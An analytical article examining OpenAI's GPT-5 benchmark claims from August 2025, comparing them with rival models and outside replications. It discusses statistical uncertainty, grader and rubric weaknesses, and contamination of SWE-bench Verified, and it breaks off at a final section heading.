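# OpenAI's benchmark claims at the launch of GPT-5, August 2025

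## What did OpenAI claim at the GPT-5 launch, and what do the tests measure?

GPT-5 is a family of large language models that OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. It became the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for free and paying users. OpenAI presented it as a big improvement on all its earlier models, and much of its evidence came from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The state of the art is the best score anyone has published on a benchmark at a given date. In its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI claimed a new state of the art in mathematics, coding, image understanding and health, and one in graduate-level science for a more expensive variant of the model.

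OpenAI claimed record scores of 94.6% on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), 84.2% on MMMU (college questions with pictures), 46.2% on HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) and 88.4% on GPQA (science questions). It also claimed 88% on Aider Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in which the model must write its solution as an edit to existing code.

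### What OpenAI released

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a system of several models. A fast model answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model, GPT-5 thinking, worked through harder ones at length before answering. A router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Paying users could also select the reasoning model themselves. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions took over.

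GPT-5 pro was the tier above these models. It spends more computation on each question, partly by working in parallel. OpenAI reported that outside experts preferred GPT-5 pro's answers to those of GPT-5 thinking 67.8% of the time, on more than 1,000 prompts.

The headline scores are for the reasoning models, run without the router. Developers using GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface got only the reasoning model, with a "reasoning effort" setting of minimal, low, medium (the default) or high that controls how long it works before answering. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the full score table, which compares GPT-5 with two reasoning models from earlier in 2025, o3 and o4-mini, all at high effort. The table omits HealthBench Hard, so the older models' scores on that test below come from a chart OpenAI published with gpt-oss, a pair of freely downloadable models released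 two days before GPT-5.

| Test | GPT-5 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, no tools | 94.6% | 88.9% | 92.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% | 69.1% | 68.1% |
| MMMU | 84.2% | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| HealthBench Hard | 46.2% | 31.6% | 17.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | 85.7% (GPT-5 pro: 88.4%) | 83.3% | 81.4% |
| Aider Polyglot | 88.0% | 79.6% | 58.2% |

The gains are very uneven. GPT-5 beat o3 by 14.6 points on HealthBench Hard but by only 1.3 on MMMU. On AIME it beat o3 by 5.7 points, but it beat the smaller o4-mini, which had scored 92.7%, by only 1.9. OpenAI claimed the GPQA record only for GPT-5 pro, and the table has no column for o3-pro, the model that GPT-5 pro replaced and its natural comparison.

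### AIME 2025 and GPQA: one right answer

AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which the Mathematical Association of America sets each year for strong high-school students. It has two papers of 15 problems each, so the AIME 2025 benchmark normally has 30 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the grader checks only whether the model's number matches the correct answer, without reading the working.

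The first problem on the 2025 AIME is among the easiest, but it shows the type of question on the test. The task is to find the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b* those numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 equals 9(*b* + 7) − 56, the first divides the second exactly when *b* + 7 divides 56. Because *b* is greater than 9, *b* + 7 must be 28 or 56, so *b* is 21 or 49, and the answer is 70.

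Each of the 30 problems is worth about 3.3 percentage points, so a single run can score 93.3% or 96.7% but nothing in between. OpenAI's 94.6% must therefore be an average over several runs.

GPQA, by David Rein and colleagues, consists of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not answer them. Guessing gets 25% right on average. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or working towards a PhD in the field got 65% right, while skilled outsiders with unrestricted web access got 34% after spending more than half an hour on each question.

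The announcement lists the test only as "GPQA", but the developer table specifies GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question is in Diamond if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. The experts' 65% is a poor baseline for GPT-5's 85.7%, though people often compare the two, because the 65% is the experts' score on the full set and Diamond includes only questions that experts had answered correctly.

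Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in a UK government library of test code, includes a sample question. Two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the solver must pick the energy difference that would make them distinguishable. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and the uncertainty is roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, that is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. The answer is 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, the only option larger than that uncertainty.

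A model's score is the share of questions for which it picks the correct letter. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. Under that rule, a few older models have scored about 15% on Diamond, well below what guessing would earn.

### MMMU: college questions with pictures

For *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) had about 50 university students gather 11,550 questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, from music to electronics. Nearly all the questions include an image, and 94% are multiple choice. One task is to find the equilibrium interest rate on a graph of supply and demand for credit-card borrowing. GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model, correctly explained that the answer lies where the curves cross, but read the crossing as 9% instead of 8%. A question can therefore test how accurately a model reads an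 image as much as its knowledge of the subject.

A program pulls the final answer out of the model's response and compares it with the answer key. If it finds no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, it picks an option at random.

OpenAI did not say which part of MMMU it used. The benchmark has 900 validation questions and 10,500 test questions. EvalScope, a testing toolkit, uses the validation questions because the test questions require submitting answers. OpenAI probably did the same. If so, GPT-5's score can be compared with human scores. Yue and colleagues gave the validation questions to 90 final-year students, three per subject, who could use textbooks but not the internet. The weakest group result was 76.2%, the middle one 82.6% and the best 88.6%. GPT-5's 84.2% falls between the middle and the best.

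### SWE-bench Verified: from bug report to hidden tests

The coding benchmark began with *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built by filtering about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that came with new tests. They also required at least one test to fail before the change and pass after it, which left 2,294 tasks.

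Many of those tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one based on a bug report about an option that the software ignored. A solution passed only if it raised a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI therefore worked with the benchmark's makers and hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks, with three people reviewing each. The screening eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores cover 477 of those.

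One task that passed the screening concerns SymPy, a library for algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The model receives this report and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. It has to find the faulty function and edit the files.

The testing software then applies the model's edit and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed on the old code and should now pass. In this example, it checks that `kernS` returns the right expression for the input in the report. The second group passed before and must still pass, to check whether the edit broke something else. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, but the edit doesn't have to match the original developer's.

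SWE-bench Verified measures how well a model fixes small, clearly described bugs. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports an analysis by Amazon that classed 87% of the issues as bug fixes. The developers who screened the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about nine in ten of them. The tasks rarely require designing a new system or working out what a vague request means.

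### HealthBench Hard: a rubric and a model as grader

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who practise in 60 countries and published it in May 2025, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The test contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and the model has to write the next reply in each. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations.

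There is no single right reply to a worried patient, so physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Rubrics have about 11 criteria on average, according to *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026). Some criteria add points for things a good reply should contain, and others subtract points for things it should avoid. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, checks the reply against each criterion in turn. The score is the net points as a share of the maximum possible. For example, if the positive criteria total 20 points, a reply that earns 12 and loses 4 for a mistake scores 8 out of 20, or 40%.

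The grader has some latitude. Its instructions, which appear in *MEDIC* (2024), include a sample criterion about the side effects of iron tablets. The criterion gives nausea, vomiting and constipation as examples, so a reply that mentions only cramps still meets it.

Penalties help to explain the low scores on the hard subset. When OpenAI released it, no model scored above 32% and many leading models scored 0, according to *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a paper on a rival medical model. GPT-4o, which GPT-5 replaced as ChatGPT's default model, was among those that scored 0. GPT-5's 46.2% is a large improvement on those scores, though it is less than half the available credit.

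OpenAI wrote this test, supplied the model that grades it and then announced the record score. That is a reason for care, but hardly proof of anything improper. Physicians wrote the criteria, and the data and grading method are public, so others can rerun the test. They may not get quite the same score if they change the grader. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 mini because they found GPT-4.1 slow and expensive. The score rates only the text of replies, which no patient acted on.

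### High effort, and no tools

OpenAI ran all its models at high reasoning effort and said that effort varies in ChatGPT, with high being the "upper bound of what a user might experience". Its launch chart for SWE-bench Verified also gave GPT-5's score without thinking, 52.8%, which is 22.1 points below the headline figure and 16.3 below o3's score. It is even slightly below the 54.6% OpenAI reported for GPT-4.1, an older model that does no extended reasoning. When the router sent a coding question to the fast model, the user probably got help closer to the 52.8% level than to the headline one.

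OpenAI published results for the gpt-oss models at each reasoning effort level, which shows the effect of the setting in more detail. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model scores 50.4% on AIME 2025 at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, all without tools.

Tools are aids, such as a Python interpreter or web search, that a model may use during a test. They change the task on AIME, where human contestants may not even use a calculator. The problem about number bases takes a little algebra by hand, but a model that can run code can try every base up to a few hundred and add up the ones that work. Tools raise the larger gpt-oss model's AIME score from 50.4% to 72.9% at low effort and from 92.5% to 97.9% at high effort. On GPQA Diamond, which requires less computation, they add less than a percentage point at high effort.

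Comparing scores with tools to scores without them can make a weaker model look better at math. The smaller gpt-oss model, which can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, scores 98.7% on AIME 2025 with tools, higher than GPT-5's 94.6% without them. Without tools, the smaller model scores 91.7%. OpenAI warned readers on its launch chart not to compare AIME results with tools directly to those of models without them.

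Every model needs tools on SWE-bench Verified because it has to search and edit files, so a fair comparison requires the same harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and step limit. Brand and Denain cite a case in which a custom harness raised the score of Claude 3.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, from 62.3% to 70.2%. That 7.9-point gain is larger than the 5.8-point gap between o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI disclosed one such difference in its own runs. It gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly, and reported that the same prompt had not helped o3.

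## Were the scores records, and did outside testers get the same results?

Outside testers who ran GPT-5 on the same tests with similar settings mostly got scores close to OpenAI's. The evidence for OpenAI's claims to record scores is weaker. Google had published a higher score on AIME 2025 six days before the launch, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had announced a slightly higher one on GPQA in July. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 was 0.4 points ahead of Anthropic's newest model, but the two companies had not used the same set of tasks. OpenAI's full score table lists only its own models, so readers can't use it to compare GPT-5 with competitors' models.

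Most published scores never get an outside check. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. GPT-5 got far more scrutiny than the typical model, and some disagreement between its testers is normal.

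### Coding: a 0.4-point lead on different tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 two days before GPT-5. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reports that the model scored 74.5% on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, but on only 477 of those tasks. OpenAI left out the other 23 because their solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", which presumably means that even the known correct fix could fail the tests on its machines. OpenAI published a list of the omitted tasks.

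GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means it solved about 357 of them. (No whole number of tasks rounds to 74.9%, so the score is probably an average over several runs.) On the full 500, it would have scored between about 71.5%, if it had failed all 23 missing tasks, and about 76%, if it had passed them all. Opus 4.1 solved about 372 of the 500, so GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 15 of the 23 to match it. At its success rate on the other 477, GPT-5 would have solved about 17 and finished about two tasks ahead.

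The 71.5% is a worst case and is probably too low, because a task that fails to run on one company's machines isn't necessarily hard. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which explains how the group runs the test, lists 16 tasks that it leaves out for similar reasons. Models had solved 11 of those at least once on another leaderboard, and Epoch AI calculated that dropping all 16 would lower GPT-5 mini's score there only from 59.9% to 59.8%. It described such exclusions as fairly common among AI developers. Anthropic, for example, had scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks and only later got all 500 to work.

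The omission looks like ordinary practice, and OpenAI disclosed it. But GPT-5's lead was so small that almost any difference in test conditions could have produced it, so the two scores are best read as a tie. The conditions also differed in other ways. Anthropic ran Opus 4.1 without extended thinking and gave it two tools, a command line and a file editor, while OpenAI ran GPT-5 at high effort with an extra prompt about checking its work.

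A later OpenAI figure is another reason not to rely on GPT-5's 74.9%. OpenAI reported 74.5% for GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 optimised for coding, according to TechRadar's report on its launch. It would be odd for the specialised version to score lower than the general one, so OpenAI may have changed the test conditions in between.

In August 2025, Vals AI, an outside company that tests models, ran 13 of them on all 500 tasks in the same harness, SWE-agent, with a limit of 150 steps per task. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark*, GPT-5 came first with 68.8%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller Anthropic model, at 65.0% and xAI's Grok 4 at 58.6%. But Vals AI doesn't mention any Claude Opus model in its discussion of the results, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 beat Anthropic's best model. GPT-5 was also the slowest, at about 39 minutes per task compared with 7 for Sonnet 4.

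On 8 August, SWE-bench's own team reported that GPT-5 was level with Sonnet 4 and behind Claude Opus 4, the predecessor of Opus 4.1. The team used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness in which the model issues one shell command at a time and reads the result. It ran GPT-5 at medium effort, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's high-effort score. The team was more impressed by the price. GPT-5 cost less to run than Sonnet 4, and GPT-5 mini scored only about five points lower than GPT-5 at less than a fifth of the cost.

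Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a profile of the model, gives 74%, the outside result closest to OpenAI's. That run probably dates from 2026. Epoch AI overhauled its harness that February and re-ran the most important models, and their scores rose significantly. The table also includes two figures from Wizwand's *Software Engineering Issue Resolution on SWE-bench 500 (test)*, a collection of published results.

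| Source of the score | Harness | Tasks | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | not named; high effort | 477 | 74.9% |
| Epoch AI | simple loop with command-line and editing tools | 484 | 74% |
| Wizwand | OpenHands | 500 | 71.8% |
| Vals AI | SWE-agent; default settings | 500 | 68.8% |
| Wizwand | mini-SWE-agent | 500 | 65% |

The scores differ by almost ten points, though they are nominally for the same model on the same test. Reasoning effort explains some of the spread, and the harness, including its step limit, probably explains much of the rest. In the SWE-bench team's run, GPT-5 gained little after about 30 steps, while Sonnet 4 kept improving until about 100, so a low step limit would favour GPT-5 over Sonnet 4.

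Models also do better with tools they know. OpenAI says it fine-tuned GPT-5 for several coding products, including its own Codex CLI. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that on that benchmark, a different coding test, GPT-5 scored 25% higher in Codex CLI than in a bare command-line harness. For the later GPT-5.4, the gap was only 4%. To address the effect of tool familiarity, Epoch AI offered every model both an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style patch tool.

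Changing the harness can also change the gap between two models' scores. o3 trailed GPT-5 by 5.8 points in OpenAI's results and by 19 points in Vals AI's, where o3 scored 49.8%. The difference is hard to explain because OpenAI's launch posts don't name the harness it used. The SWE-bench team thought it was Agentless, a system that drafts many one-shot edits and picks the best. But OpenAI said GPT-5 made 45% fewer tool calls than o3, which sounds more like a model working step by step.

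### AIME 2025: Google had already published 99.2%

xAI and Google had each released a model that spends extra computation on exploring several lines of thought in parallel, as GPT-5 pro does. xAI's was Grok 4 Heavy, which it announced on 9 July in xAI's *Grok 4* (2025). Google's was Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, from 1 August. The scores below are the developers' own.

| Model | Parallel computation | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
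|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | no | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5 pro | yes | no record claimed | 88.4% |
| Grok 4 | no | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | yes | 100% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | yes | 99.2% | not in its model card |

OpenAI's claim was about AIME without tools, so Grok 4 Heavy's perfect score may not contradict it. Weights & Biases' *xAI launches Grok 4* reproduces xAI's figures and labels the standard models' scores "no tool", but not Heavy's. Heavy could probably run code during the test, which is a big advantage on AIME.

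Deep Think's 99.2% is harder to dismiss, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports it in a comparison limited to models "without additional tool calls enabled". But Google DeepMind took its scores from the Gemini app, and Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) says that Deep Think automatically uses code execution and web search there. Unless Google left those tools on for the test, GPT-5's 94.6% was not the state of the art in August 2025.

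OpenAI's best defence is that Deep Think was a different kind of product. It was available only to subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan, with a fixed number of prompts a day, and the comparable OpenAI model was GPT-5 pro. Among the models that don't compute in parallel, GPT-5 did have the highest score, followed by OpenAI's o4-mini at 92.7%. OpenAI could fairly have claimed the record within that group, but its actual claim was broader.

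Outside testers got nearly the same score as the 94.6% OpenAI reported. The MathArena project, run by researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, gave each model four attempts at every problem. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report in *MathArena* that GPT-5 at high effort scored 95.0%, or 114 correct answers out of 120. Grok 4 scored 90.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 87.5%, also close to what their developers had reported. The published comparison doesn't include Deep Think or Grok 4 Heavy.

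MathArena's results were less favorable to GPT-5 on HMMT, a harder contest that OpenAI included in its full score table but not among its headline claims. OpenAI reported 93.3%, but Balunović and colleagues measured 88.3%, behind Grok 4's 92.5%. Averaged over four contests, GPT-5 still came first, with 91.3% to Grok 4's 90.4%.

Vals AI's *AIME Benchmark* also put GPT-5 first, with 93.4%. That score is not directly comparable with OpenAI's because it combines the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 papers, with eight runs on each year's set. In the later results in Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), Grok 4 scored 90.6%. Claude Opus 4.1, which was level with GPT-5 on bug fixing, was far behind it in competition mathematics, at 78.2% with thinking switched on.

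LayerLens, another testing company, got two quite different scores. Its *GPT-5 on AIME 2025* (2025) reports 96.7% for the default setting, or 29 problems out of 30. Its example of a failure is an answer of "336" where the answer key had "336 degrees". AIME answers are whole numbers, so GPT-5 was right and the key was wrong, and the true score was probably 100%. Yet LayerLens' *GPT-5 (high) on AIME 2025* reports only 90.0% for high effort, where GPT-5 should do at least as well. With 30 problems, a few unlucky answers or grading errors are enough to produce that gap. MathArena's figure deserves more weight because its team used four attempts per problem and checked answers by hand when its automatic graders disagreed.

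### GPQA: a difference of one question

OpenAI claimed the GPQA record for GPT-5 pro, which scored 88.4% without tools, but Grok 4 Heavy's score of 88.9% was already public. Beebom's *Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records* and Weights & Biases both report the Grok score. The difference between the two models is about one question out of the 198 in GPQA Diamond.

OpenAI's claim may still hold if Grok 4 Heavy had tools, because the claim covers only scores "without tools". The highest rival score clearly labeled "no tool" is the standard Grok 4's 87.5%, which GPT-5 pro beat by about two questions. Tools add little on GPQA, but here a gain of less than a percentage point would change the order.

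The ordinary GPT-5 scored 85.7%, below both Grok 4's score and the 86.4% that Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* lists for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's own runs came out almost the same as the companies' figures: 87% for Grok 4, 86% for GPT-5 and 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is good evidence that OpenAI reported GPT-5's score accurately and that GPT-5 didn't lead on this test.

The GPT-5 pro score was harder to check. At launch, OpenAI's programming interface offered three sizes of GPT-5 but not GPT-5 pro. Outside testers had to pay for ChatGPT's Pro plan and enter the questions there, without the controlled settings they normally rely on. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* dates the model's release to 7 October 2025, when it reached the programming interface. For the two months before that, readers largely had to trust OpenAI's own report of the 88.4% score.

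Epoch AI's profile of GPT-5 pro still has no GPQA Diamond result, but it shows a clear gain over GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where pro scored 32% and GPT-5 scored 25%. That makes a 2.7-point gain on GPQA believable, though still unconfirmed.

### Images and health: neighbouring tests

OpenAI's scores on MMMU (84.2%) and HealthBench Hard (46.2%) are harder to check against the same outside sources. Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* lists the tests used by that company, which runs many benchmarks itself. For images it uses MMMU-Pro, a revision of MMMU that makes guessing and shortcuts harder, and for health it uses the full HealthBench. Results on those tests can't confirm OpenAI's scores.

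GPT-5's score on image questions depends a good deal on the version of the benchmark. OpenAI's own figure was 78.4% on MMMU-Pro, almost six points lower than on MMMU. GPT-5 led o3 by only 2.0 points on MMMU-Pro and 1.3 on MMMU, and a slightly different way of running the test could plausibly erase a lead that small. Its lead on HealthBench Hard was 14.6 points, so a rerun with another grader would be less likely to put o3 back in front.

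### First overall, by a small margin

Two organisations each combined many tests into a single ranking, and both put GPT-5 first. One of them, Artificial Analysis, had early access from OpenAI and published its results on launch day. Only two of the eight benchmarks in its index, AIME and GPQA Diamond, were among OpenAI's headline tests. The others tested skills such as scientific coding, instruction following and reasoning over long documents. GPT-5 set a record on the index, scoring 68 at high reasoning effort (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis*, 2025).

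In the same report, GPT-5's score depended heavily on the effort setting. It scored 67 at medium, about level with o3; 64 at low, below o3; and only 44 at minimal, close to the older GPT-4.1. Artificial Analysis also wrote that the gain over o3 was "not comparable" to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

OpenAI had also said that GPT-5 with thinking outperformed o3 while producing 50–80% fewer output tokens, the word fragments that models generate and developers pay for. But Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5 used more tokens than o3 to achieve its record score on the index at high effort, 82 million compared with 50 million. At minimal effort, GPT-5 used 3.5 million. OpenAI's claim could still be true for other tests or lower effort settings.

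Epoch AI's capabilities index uses results from many benchmarks to put models on a common scale. GPT-5 scored 150, the highest of the 136 models that Epoch AI was tracking at the time of the release. Its lead was narrow, with Grok 4 and o3-pro at 147 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 145. For comparison, the best model in late 2026 is at 173. GPT-5 didn't lead on every test. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract pattern puzzles, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 10% and Grok 4 at 16%.

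## Were the tests already too easy or too flawed to rank the best models?

On AIME, GPQA, SWE-bench Verified and MMMU, GPT-5's lead over the closest model in the comparisons below was small enough to be due to chance. AIME 2025 was also close to saturation, where top models score too near a benchmark's practical ceiling for it to separate them. Many SWE-bench Verified tasks reject correct solutions, and later models had memorised some of the answers, but OpenAI documented these problems only in February 2026. HealthBench Hard, by contrast, had plenty of room left and GPT-5 gained a lot on it, though there are objections to how it awards points.

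### How much of a lead could be chance?

The 30 problems on AIME are a small sample of the problems that could have been set, and a model that happens to get a favourable set will score higher than it would on similar problems in general. If a model has probability *p* of getting a question right, the standard error of its score on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is the typical gap between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For one run of AIME at 94.6%, it is √(0.946 × 0.054/30), or about 4 percentage points.

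One model's lead over another is less certain than either model's score, because both scores could be off. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the lead is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors. As a rule of thumb, a lead of less than two standard errors could easily be luck.

| Test | Questions | Standard error of score | Lead | Standard error of lead |
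|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, one run | 30 | 4.1 | 1.9 over o4-mini | 6.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (GPT-5 pro) | 198 | 2.3 | 0.9 over Grok 4 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 477 | 2.0 | 0.4 over Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 477 | 2.0 | 5.8 over o3 | 2.9 |
| MMMU, if *n* is 900 | 900 | 1.2 | 1.3 over o3 | 1.7 |

GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4.1 is a seventh of its standard error. Taken alone, that implies about a 56% chance that GPT-5 was better at fixing bugs. Its lead over o3 on the same test is two standard errors, so that improvement is probably real. If OpenAI used MMMU's 10,500 test questions instead, GPT-5's 1.3-point lead on MMMU would have a standard error of only 0.5 points and would look reliable.

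These figures are somewhat pessimistic, partly because repeated runs average out the luck in whether a model solves a problem on a given attempt. But MathArena's 120 answers came from only 30 different problems, so the standard error of 2 points that the formula gives for 120 answers is too small for predicting a score on next year's exam.

Testing both models on identical questions also reduces the effect of luck on the lead. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, so much of the luck cancels out. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the lead. Suppose that, of 900 MMMU questions, GPT-5 alone got 36 right and o3 alone got 24 right. The lead is 12 questions, or 1.3 points, and its standard error is about √60/900, or 0.9 points, half the figure in the table. These counts are invented because the real calculation requires results for each question, and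 OpenAI's launch table gives only totals.

### AIME had almost no room left

GPT-5 missed an average of 1.6 of the 30 AIME problems. Grok 4 Heavy already had a perfect score, possibly with tools, and GPT-5 pro also got 100% when it could run Python, according to The Day After AI's *OpenAI GPT-5 Pro Scores 100% on AIME 2025 Math Exam*. Later models can match those perfect scores but can't beat them.

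Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data, is harder to rule out. Students sat the 2025 papers in February, six months before the launch, and a memorised answer earns the same credit as one the model worked out. Some indirect evidence suggests that leaks weren't the main reason for GPT-5's score. It scored 91% in Epoch AI's test on OTIS Mock AIME, practice papers in the same style, and 88.3% in MathArena's test on the harder HMMT. Those problems could have leaked too, but GPT-5 clearly didn't need the AIME answers to do well at this kind of mathematics. Leaks could still explain its 1.9-point lead over o4-mini, which amounts to little more than half a problem.

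GPQA left more room for higher scores than AIME did. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-5 scored 86% and the best score is now 97%, so GPQA could still measure progress after the launch.

### HealthBench Hard: a large gain, with some doubts about the points

The formula above doesn't quite apply to HealthBench Hard, because each conversation earns a partial score. But even if scores typically varied by 50 points from one conversation to the next, the standard error over 1,000 conversations would be only 1.6 points, so chance can't explain GPT-5's 14.6-point lead over o3.

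Using GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench answers is a less serious problem than it may seem. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite an agreement score of 0.709 between GPT-4.1 and physicians, where 1 is perfect. That is low, but physicians agreed with each other about equally well, and they split on 22.5% of the cases. Outsiders have also reproduced the results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 cases, and *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 15.7% on HealthBench Hard, where OpenAI had published 16%. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* reports that the grader matched physicians' verdicts on 189 of 197 items after the physicians had settled their disagreements.

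A bigger weakness of the rubrics is that they often miss dangerous mistakes. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), Farrow, Li and colleagues took o3's answers to questions from a 500-question sample of HealthBench and had another model insert one medical error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged that about 80% of the errors could change a diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common result was no change in the score. Counting ties as half, the original answer beat the damaged one 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In one example, a hundredfold dosing error made no visible difference to the score. Rubrics work best on errors their writers anticipated, and the writers can't list every wrong dose in advance.

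*GAPS* (2025) makes another criticism, that physicians weighted the criteria without a stated rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. Results from a related test, HealthBench Professional, suggest that this matters more for the absolute score than for the ranking. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) split that test's bundled criteria, such as "at least one of the following", into separate items. Scores on the affected conversations moved by up to 15.9 points, but the order of the six models stayed the same.

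Reply length is the objection that bears most directly on GPT-5's gain, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a small medical model, corrects for this by subtracting 7.84 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points for shorter replies. KMed-31B's replies average about 4,100 characters, and its corrected score is 25.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model whose replies average 1,700 characters, has a corrected score of 41.2%. Without the correction, KMed-31B would lead by about 42% to 39%. At that rate, GPT-5's whole lead over o3 would disappear if its replies were about 1,900 characters longer than o3's. They may not have been, but without both models' reply lengths, no one can say how much of the 14.6-point lead reflects better medical advice.

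### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Half a year after the launch, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, out of 500, that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problems they flagged. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

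The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details of the original developer's solution. In one task, from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the bug report, so a model that fixes the bug but gives its function a different name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. A SymPy task describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

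This was much worse than outsiders had expected. In June 2025, Brand and Denain checked 40 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve, and estimated that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. OpenAI's count comes to at least 16%, even if none of the 362 tasks it didn't audit has a flaw.

OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. It first noticed this when GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from a later release of the software.

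OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three newer models had memorized: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task description, the correct fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out memorized material. A second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce fixes or exact details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a developer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the correct fix when given only the task's ID number.

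OpenAI used GPT-5 to do the questioning and did not report questioning GPT-5 itself, so the audit isn't direct evidence that GPT-5 had memorised anything. GPT-5 probably had seen some of the fixes, because the projects are public and half of the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain had rated the contamination risk as high before the launch. But GPT-5's competitors could have seen the same fixes, and the audit gives no estimate of how many points any model gained.

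### A fair ceiling near 84%

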